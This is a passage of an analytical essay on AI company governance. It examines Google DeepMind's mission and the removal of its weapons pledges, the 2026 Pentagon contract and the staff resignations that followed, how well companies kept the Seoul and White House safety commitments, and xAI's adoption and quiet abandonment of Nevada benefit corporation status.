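The last change coincided with Google's merger of DeepMind and Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, in April 2023, under pressure from ChatGPT. "Solve intelligence" describes a scientific problem that a laboratory could work on for decades without selling anything, while "build AI" also describes a product business. The new wording matched what the organisation was already doing. OpenAI likewise began to call itself a builder of AI only after it had started selling access to its models.

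"Responsibly" was added at the same time, and it is the only word in the current mission that restricts how DeepMind works. In its description for ACL 2020, a conference it sponsored, DeepMind had made the stronger claim of "ensuring safety and ethics are the highest priority". That wording puts safety and ethics above profit, whereas a company can act responsibly and still trade some safety for speed. Google DeepMind's current website describes its staff as building AI "safely and responsibly", but the mission sentence, which also appears on pages such as *Finding humour in AI*, has only "responsibly".

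### A mission in a set of accounts

Putting a mission in statutory accounts gives it very little force. Section 172 of the UK's Companies Act 2006 requires directors to promote the company's success for the benefit of its shareholders, while having regard to matters such as employees, suppliers, the community and the environment. Large companies must explain each year how their directors considered these matters. DeepMind's 2024 accounts repeat the mission under the heading "Reputation, community, and environment", as one sign that the directors had done so. Alphabet also publishes the explanation separately, as DeepMind's *Directors' Duties under section 172 of the Companies Act*.

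The shareholder whose benefit counts is DeepMind Holdings Limited, another Alphabet company. It has at least 75% of the votes and can appoint and remove the directors, according to *DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED*, the Companies House entry in the UK's company register. There were two directors in 2024, and Hassabis was not one of them. All of the company's revenue that year, £1.325 billion, came from research it did for the rest of the group. Its staff work for other Alphabet companies, and Google LLC has promised in writing to keep funding it for at least a year at a time. If the directors ignored the mission, only the company's parent would have a real claim against them.

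English law would have allowed a stronger commitment. Under section 172, if a company's purposes include something besides its shareholders' benefit, its directors must pursue those purposes too. DeepMind's accounts mention no such purpose. Even if DeepMind had one, holders of 75% of the votes can normally rewrite a UK company's constitution, so Alphabet could remove the purpose unless somebody outside the group had a right to object.

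### The ethics board and the talks on independence

DeepMind's founders tried to get something stronger, but most of what is known comes from press reports. When Google bought the company in 2014, reporters learned that the deal included an ethics board to oversee the technology. DeepMind later acknowledged that the board existed but declined to name its members. Neither company has published the agreement behind it, so outsiders can't tell what the board could decide or whether it ever met.

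The Economist's magazine 1843 published the most detailed account in 2019. According to Futurism's summary, Hassabis protected DeepMind's independence through internal safeguards, including an ethics board that he and his original team, rather than Google, controlled. If the report is right, the founders had obtained in a private contract something like Anthropic's later trust, though they had a personal stake, since they had sold their company to Google and worked there.

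The founders also wanted a new legal form. Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that Google called off the negotiations in late April 2021. DeepMind's managers had proposed several options, including a partial spinout and a legal structure that nonprofit groups use. In Britain that is often a company limited by guarantee, which has no shares and so can't pay dividends. An ethics board staffed mostly by Google executives would instead review DeepMind's work.

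A board that the founders controlled is hard to reconcile with a board full of Google executives. The two reports may concern different boards, or the founders may have lost control in between. Either way, Google had the final say by 2021. DeepMind had little to bargain with because it depended on Google for money and computing power, and the Alphabet group had written off about £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debts in 2019. OpenAI and Anthropic settled their unusual structures before most of their investors arrived, whereas DeepMind was asking its owner to give up control of a company it had already bought.

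In October 2017, DeepMind announced a research unit called DeepMind Ethics & Society, with named advisers including the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The unit studied the social effects of AI and had no authority over Google. In March 2019, Google announced an external council on AI ethics, but dissolved it little more than a week later, after employees objected to one of its members.

### The list of 2018 and its removal

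Google made its most specific promise about AI in its AI Principles, which came out of a dispute with its staff. In 2017 Google joined Project Maven, a US military programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a letter against the work, and some resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published the principles on June 7, 2018.

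The principles set general objectives, such as being socially beneficial and avoiding unfair bias. They also listed four kinds of application that Google would not pursue: technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons and other technology whose main purpose was to injure people, surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", and anything whose purpose violated widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Pichai added that Google would keep working with governments and the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity and search and rescue.

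Like Anthropic's original pledge to pause, the list was something outsiders could check, since it is usually easy to tell whether a targeting system is a weapon. It still left Google a lot of room, because Google sells general-purpose models and cloud services, whose main purpose is almost never to injure people, even if a customer uses them that way. In 2021, with the list in force, Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) describes Nimbus as supplying AI tools to Israel's military and leading weapons manufacturers.

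On February 4, 2025, Google removed the list. The Star's *Google drops pledge not to use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2025) quotes the replacement, a section on responsible development and deployment. In it, Google says it will use "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to align its work with users' goals, social responsibility, and "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

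The last phrase comes from the 2018 list, where it described a type of project that Google would refuse. Now it is one of several things that a review process should take into account. Nothing in the new text replaces the ban on weapons, since international law permits most weapons and a promise to respect it is not a promise not to build them. The new text also makes it much harder for critics to show that Google has broken its principles, because a company can nearly always point to some oversight and due diligence.

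Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president, gave Google's reasons in a blog post the same day. One was that the technology had changed a great deal since 2018, according to TRT World's *Google quietly drops its promise to keep AI out of warfare and spying* (2025). According to Fortune (2025), the other was global competition for AI leadership, and they wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development" and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together.

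The second reason has merit. Someone who thinks democracies need good military technology could reasonably conclude that a blanket refusal by one of the best AI companies does more harm than good. But this supports narrowing the weapons ban more than deleting everything. Google could have allowed defensive systems, or work for democratic governments only, and it is difficult to see why competition with China would require dropping the promise against surveillance that violates international norms. Google also didn't make this argument openly. Bicheno (2025), in *If you don’t like Google’s AI principles… well, it has others*, pointed out that the blog post did not draw attention to the removal, which The Washington Post first reported. When the news agency AFP asked about the change, a spokesperson referred it to the same post, which did not mention the old promises.

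The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American rights group, objected the next day. Its *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) argues that the new language is vague enough to let Google pursue military weapons and surveillance. Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, made much the same complaint in a published letter to Google, noting that the blog post's nearest reference to the change was a commitment to "pursue AI responsibly". Google had dropped its specific promises but kept the word "responsibly", which is also the word that expresses safety in DeepMind's mission.

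Neither objection had any legal consequence, because Google had only changed its own web page, and had done so in public.

### The Pentagon contract of 2026

Fourteen months later, in April 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for classified work, a deal that would have been very awkward under the old list. On May 1 the Department of War named Google among eight companies with such agreements, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

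The main terms of Google's contract with the government are known through a BBC report of October 2026, which *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026) retells for Chinese readers. The contract lets the government use Google's models for any lawful government purpose, but it also has a line against using them for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control.

On a natural reading, that line permits both uses once there is appropriate oversight, but it does not define "appropriate". Anthropic lost its Pentagon business earlier in the year because it would not give way on the same two subjects. Google's contract mentions both subjects but leaves most of the decision to the customer. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who resigned from Google DeepMind in October, told the BBC that Google seemed to have no right to control or veto the Pentagon's use of its AI, and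 only limited knowledge of that use.

The contract probably complies with the 2025 principles, which include "appropriate human oversight" in nearly the same words as the contract. It would have been hard to reconcile with the 2018 list. Fighting a war is a lawful government purpose, and a company that permits every lawful purpose on a classified network can't also promise not to deploy its technology for weapons.

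Employees objected, as they had in 2018. About 600 reportedly opposed the deal (Kanchwala, 2026, *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'*). In June a Google director (a manager, not a board member) resigned over the company's military contracts, a decision that had become "unavoidable" (Collins, 2026, *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*).

Alex Turner, then a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, spent months urging the company to accept stronger restrictions and drafted a framework of red lines for government contracts. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, published in July, Turner recounts that senior managers had insisted Google would not give in, that nobody evaluated the framework, and that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Google still signed its own deal. Turner also reports that Hassabis insisted the AI Principles "haven't changed".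 That would be correct if Hassabis meant since February 2025, but plainly wrong if he meant since 2018.

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, resigned in October over Google's work for the American and Israeli militaries. She had joined in 2023 to work on routing power through electrical grids, a job that closely fit the company's stated mission. In a letter to colleagues, which Biddle quotes, she wrote that AI could "benefit humanity" in a "fantasy world" where it cut waste and protected ecosystems, but that Google was not building it in that world. She told the BBC that, in principle, her contract forbids her to criticise Google for the rest of her life.

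Google replied to the BBC that it follows a consistent process for public-sector contracts, including compliance with its acceptable use policy and AI Principles, and that staff have safe channels for raising concerns. This accurately describes what the principles now require, which is a process.

Staff protest worked in 2018 but failed in 2026. The 2026 group had 600 people, compared with about 4,000 in 2018, though the company had roughly doubled in size. The market had also changed, since seven other companies had signed similar agreements and the Pentagon had just punished the one that refused. The missing list may also have made some difference. In 2018 the staff had to persuade Google to adopt a rule. If that rule had still been in place in 2026, they could have asked managers why the company was breaking it.

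### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Seoul commitments

Google made a more precisely testable promise at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, when it and fifteen other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to publish a framework for handling severe risks, assess those risks before deploying a model, be publicly transparent about how they were doing this, and explain what part outsiders such as governments played in the assessments. A company may withhold information that would increase risk, or sensitive commercial information if the harm of disclosing it would be disproportionate to the benefit to society.

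Google published a framework in time. On March 25, 2025, it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then arguably the strongest model in the world, and labelled it "experimental". The public could use it immediately, but Google had not published a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Google published a six-page card on April 16, which experts called thin, and a fuller version on April 28.

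In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. They argued that releasing Gemini 2.5 without details of its safety testing set a dangerous precedent, and that labelling a publicly available model "experimental" didn't excuse the company. Google had said in the spring that it had tested the model internally and would publish more documentation once it was no longer experimental. It replied to the letter that it was meeting its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had checked the model.

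Google has a decent defence based on the wording of the Seoul commitments, which require transparency but set no deadline and do not clearly require a report for each model. It can argue that publishing its results a month late still met them. The critics have a stronger argument about the commitments' purpose, because a safety report is most useful to the public before people start relying on the model, and most of the testing described in the report must have been finished by the time the model was released.

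A more specific promise that Google had made a year earlier fits the case better. In July 2023 it was one of seven companies that gave the White House eight voluntary commitments, including one to report publicly on new models' capabilities, limitations and safety evaluations. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) quotes the scope of that first version as models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Google was advertising Gemini 2.5 Pro in similar terms. This promise had no deadline either, but it covered public releases, and a model that anyone can open in a browser is publicly released. Google came close to breaking the promise, and arguably did break it for 22 days.

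No government penalised Google, and neither document gave any government the power to do so. California's SB 53 has filled part of that gap since January 2026 by requiring developers to publish a transparency report on a new frontier model by the time they deploy it. Google could still argue that a release doesn't count as deployment, because the law exempts giving outsiders access mainly to evaluate a model.

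### Scoring sixteen companies on their promises

Wang and colleagues tried to measure how well companies kept all eight of the White House commitments, which sixteen companies had signed by July 2024. The team divided the commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the text, such as whether a company shares information with government or reports its safety evaluations. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own published documents showed that it had done so, and 0 otherwise. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, using documents from before the end of 2024. They agreed on 363, about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

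The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, came last with 13%. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September 2023 averaged 45%.

The weakest area was protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, from theft. Eleven companies scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average as both 17% and 22.9%, but only 17% is possible. The commitment has three indicators and no company met all of them, so even if each of the other five companies had met two, the average would have been below 21%.

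Google missed seven indicators. Like most of the other companies, it could not show that it shared non-public safety information with the US government, or that its adversarial testing covered every type of risk in the commitments. It was one of only two companies credited with giving their trust and safety teams real authority, because it had built those teams' assessments into its model launch process. OpenAI, which scored highest overall, did not get that credit.

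The scores measure published evidence, so a company's conduct can be better or worse than its score. A company that guards its model weights well but doesn't disclose this gets no credit for it, and there are good security reasons not to disclose it. The researchers also gave credit for a constructive step even when the company did something else that undercut it. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its work with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse material. Four of the indicators concern labelling AI-made audio and images, and companies that made no such models generally passed all four. Those four were worth 13 percentage points, equal to Apple's total score.

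A high score is also weak evidence that the promise changed anything. All sixteen companies reported their models' capabilities, which they would have done anyway to attract customers. None met the indicator on helping citizens understand the technology, work that has little commercial value. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would count as keeping them, and that companies report after six months on what they did for each one. Their evidence stops in December 2024, less than three months before Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, so Google's 77% reflects neither the late model card nor the deletion of its list of forbidden applications. The White House commitments never covered that list.

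## xAI's benefit corporation status, adopted and dropped

For about a year, xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, had a legal duty to pursue the public's benefit, which Google DeepMind never had. Elon Musk founded xAI in Nevada in 2023, and it soon became a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of the PBC. It gave up the status in May 2024 without announcing it, and its lawyers were still calling it a benefit corporation in court a year later.

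### What xAI filed in Nevada

X.AI Corp. began on March 9, 2023, as an ordinary for-profit company. SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), a printout from Nevada's business portal, lists only two filings by the evening of April 14, the original articles of incorporation and one other that is not an amendment. Future of Life Institute's *Company Structure and Mandate* (2026), part of an index that grades AI companies on safety, reports that xAI became a benefit corporation in April 2023, based on research by the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST). If both are right, xAI amended its articles in the second half of April.

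The Information reported the new status in December 2023, citing a filing from late November. xAI may have made a second filing that repeated the status, which would explain the two dates. In its counterclaims against Musk, OpenAI (2025) alleges that he had his wealth manager register an earlier PBC in Delaware in September 2017, called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc., as the for-profit company that he wanted to control.

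Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Jumps on the Bandwagon of Rich Startups ‘Benefiting Humanity’* quotes the purpose xAI gave, a "material positive impact on society and the environment". That wording comes from Nevada's benefit corporation statute (Nevada Legislature, *Benefit Corporations*, 2026), where it is the core of the definition of "general public benefit". Every Nevada benefit corporation must pursue that benefit, whatever its business.

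Nevada also lets a company add a specific benefit, and one of the statute's examples is promoting "the arts, sciences or advancement of knowledge". xAI's public mission, to understand the universe, would have fitted that example, but no published account of the filing quotes a specific benefit or anything about AI or safety. Delaware requires a specific benefit, so Anthropic had to state one, and the one it stated concerns AI.

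### How Nevada's law differs from Delaware's

| | Nevada benefit corporation | Delaware PBC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated benefit | General benefit to society and the environment; a specific one is optional | At least one specific benefit |
| Directors' duty | Consider seven sets of interests | Balance three sets of interests |
| Report | Every year, to shareholders and on the company's website | Every two years, to shareholders |
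| Who can sue | The company, any director, holders of 2% of any class or series of shares, owners of 5% of a parent company, anyone the articles authorise | Holders of 2% of all shares or, in a listed company, of $2 million worth if that is less |
| Vote to end the status | Two-thirds of every class and series | Majority of the voting shares |

The seven interests in Nevada include employees, customers, the communities where the company has facilities, and "the local and global environment". Directors must consider how their decisions affect each one, but they don't have to put any first unless the company has said it will prioritise a specific benefit. "Consider" is slightly weaker than Delaware's "balance", since a Nevada board could arguably do its duty by reading a memo on air pollution and then giving it no weight.

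Benefit corporation status also adds less to directors' freedom in Nevada than in Delaware, because Nevada's ordinary corporate law already lets directors consider society's interests. In the earlier example of a three-month delay, directors of an ordinary Nevada company may openly count the expected $800 million of harm to outsiders, while directors of a benefit corporation must at least consider it.

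Nevada is stricter about reporting. Each year the company must describe how it pursued the public benefit and what got in the way, and the board must give its opinion on whether the company failed in any material respect. The company can leave directors' pay and confidential information out of the version on its website. It assesses itself against a standard written by an independent organisation, and nobody has to audit the result. The Decoder overstated the requirement when xAI's status became news, writing that an outsider would have to assess the company every year. The standard must cover overall social and environmental performance, so the report would probably tell readers more about pay and energy use than about whether a chatbot is safe.

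Nevada also makes it easier to sue over the public benefit. For a hypothetical private company worth $24 billion that has sold one small series of shares worth $100 million, shareholders in Delaware would together need $480 million of stock to sue. In Nevada, a single holder of $2 million of the small series could sue, and so could a lone director with no shares. Plaintiffs stand to gain little in either state. A Nevada court can't award damages against a company for failing to create a public benefit, though it can make the company pay the plaintiff's legal costs if the failure had no justification. The public has no right to sue in either state.

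### The vote in May 2024

xAI ended its status by amending its articles again, to delete the statement that it was a benefit corporation. Nevada requires at least two-thirds of the votes in every class and series of shares, including shares that normally carry no vote. In the example above, someone with a little over $33 million of the small series could have blocked the change at a $24 billion company. Delaware has had no comparable hurdle since 2020.

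Shareholders who object when a company becomes a benefit corporation can make it buy their shares at market value, but the benefit corporation chapter gives no such right to those who object when the company drops that status.

xAI's shareholder list from 2024 isn't public, so outsiders can't tell how many people had to agree. It is unlikely that many of them minded. Investors who bought into a Musk company in 2023 were probably betting on Musk, and the public benefit in the articles was standard wording that gave them nothing.

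xAI appears never to have explained the decision. Two things happened at about the same time, though neither is evidence of a motive. If xAI used the calendar year for its accounts, its first annual benefit report was due by about April 29, 2024, and no such report seems to be public. xAI also announced $6 billion of new funding in May. If it had kept the status until after the sale, investors in a new series of shares would have had their own vote on ending it.

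### Fifteen months of wrong descriptions

The amendment was a public record from the day Nevada accepted it, but nobody had to announce it. LASST reported it on August 25, 2025.

xAI joined Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in November 2024 as a "Nevada benefit corporation", six months after it had stopped being one. On May 22, 2025, xAI's *Second Amended Complaint* (2025) used the description again, once on the cover and twice in the text. In one of those passages, xAI wrote that it was suing so that AI would develop "in a safe and responsible manner for all stakeholders and society at large". A footnote partly excuses the May version, because the judge had limited what the plaintiffs could change and they had carried over most of the text, but it doesn't explain why the description was wrong in November.

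Carelessness seems more likely than deceit, since xAI's legal status gave it no obvious advantage in the case and anyone could check it. OpenAI's lawyers didn't check it, and they also called xAI a public benefit corporation in their April 2025 counterclaims. They had good reason to check, because Musk was accusing OpenAI of abandoning a public mission when his own company had dropped its legal commitment to one.

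Journalists and commentators also treated xAI as a benefit corporation after it had dropped the status. In May 2025, Fortune named xAI and Anthropic as examples of AI companies that had chosen the form. JD Supra's *From Algorithms to Altruism*, a legal commentary, discussed the risks xAI's investors were taking by accepting a benefit corporation, although xAI was no longer one. Basis Point Insight's *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End* used xAI to argue that PBC status is "ethics-washing", a way of looking accountable while avoiding oversight. xAI supports that argument better than the article suggests, because for more than a year it had the reputation of a benefit corporation without the legal duties.

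According to LASST's dates, xAI was a benefit corporation for about thirteen months. The public knew this for only the last five months, and continued to believe it for fifteen months after xAI dropped the status.

### "Understand the universe" inside SpaceX

xAI's mission statement has lasted much longer than its legal status. According to CoinGape's *Elon Musk’s xAI Adopts Benefit Corporation Model, Following OpenAI’s Lead*, Musk presented the company in 2023 as an attempt to understand the universe. The usual full version is "understand the true nature of the universe". It is a scientific aim, closer to DeepMind's old "solve intelligence" than to OpenAI's promise to benefit everyone. A company could achieve it and keep the results to itself.

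In March 2025, xAI bought X, the social network formerly called Twitter, which Musk also controlled. He wrote that the combined company would stay true to a mission of seeking truth and advancing knowledge. In February 2026 his rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI. Four months later, SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) included the old phrase in a larger mission to settle people on other planets, "to understand the true nature of the universe", and to carry consciousness beyond the solar system. The filing describes Grok as a "truth-seeking" model and defines truth-seeking as the relentless pursuit of what is objectively true.

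In the summary that opens the S-1, the closest SpaceX comes to a public benefit is its goal of making AI "a force for human flourishing and a benefit to civilization". The goal is part of an argument that data centres on Earth will overload power grids and that solar-powered ones in orbit won't, so the harm SpaceX promises to avoid is "terrestrial resource depletion and instability". An investor could hardly sue over a goal worded like that, and it doesn't cover the safety of the AI itself.

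The purpose clause in SpaceX's *Restated Certificate of Formation* (Texas's term for a certificate of incorporation) names no public benefit. It says the company's purpose is to engage in "any lawful act or activity" open to a for-profit corporation. The wording is the same in the *Certificate of Formation* from SpaceX's 2024 move to Texas, so it did not change when SpaceX bought xAI. Texas has allowed companies to become public benefit corporations since 2017, but SpaceX has not done so. The holding company for xAI is now a limited liability company, so it cannot hold Nevada's benefit corporation status, which is open only to corporations.

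SpaceX's S-1 uses the term "public benefit corporation" to describe a customer, Anthropic. A reader in the Hacker News thread *SpaceX S-1* quoted a passage from the filing that gives the terms on which Anthropic rents computing power from SpaceX. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month, more than SpaceX's whole AI segment earned in the first quarter of 2026.

### Who had to agree

Nevada's safeguards look stronger than Delaware's on paper, but they protected the mission less than the arrangements at OpenAI or Anthropic do. Only xAI's investors, its directors and the company itself had a right to block the change or to sue. At OpenAI the nonprofit would have to approve such a change, and at Anthropic a board whose majority the trust can elect would have to propose it. A determined company might still make the change, but it would have to persuade someone who doesn't profit from it.

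Dropping the status changed little about the directors' duty, since the stated benefit was standard wording and the directors may still consider society if they want to, but the annual report would have mattered. In June 2024, weeks after the status ended, xAI's plan for a giant data centre in Memphis became public, and residents later complained about pollution from the gas turbines that powered it. A benefit corporation's board would have had to consider the local environment and the surrounding community in deciding on the project. By the end of April 2025, xAI would also have had to publish a report on 2024, including the board's opinion on whether the company had failed to benefit society. Nothing suggests that xAI dropped the status because of Memphis.

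A listed company has to send its shareholders a public document before a vote like this one, so Anthropic could not now drop its PBC status unnoticed. Nevada could easily stop private companies from dropping theirs unnoticed by requiring them to announce the change on the website where they already have to post their reports.

Stopping a company from dropping its benefit corporation status is harder. Nevada lets a company's articles give any named outsider the right to sue over the public benefit, so xAI could have chosen a safety group or a university. But the shareholders could have deleted that right in the same vote that ended the status, without the outsider's consent.
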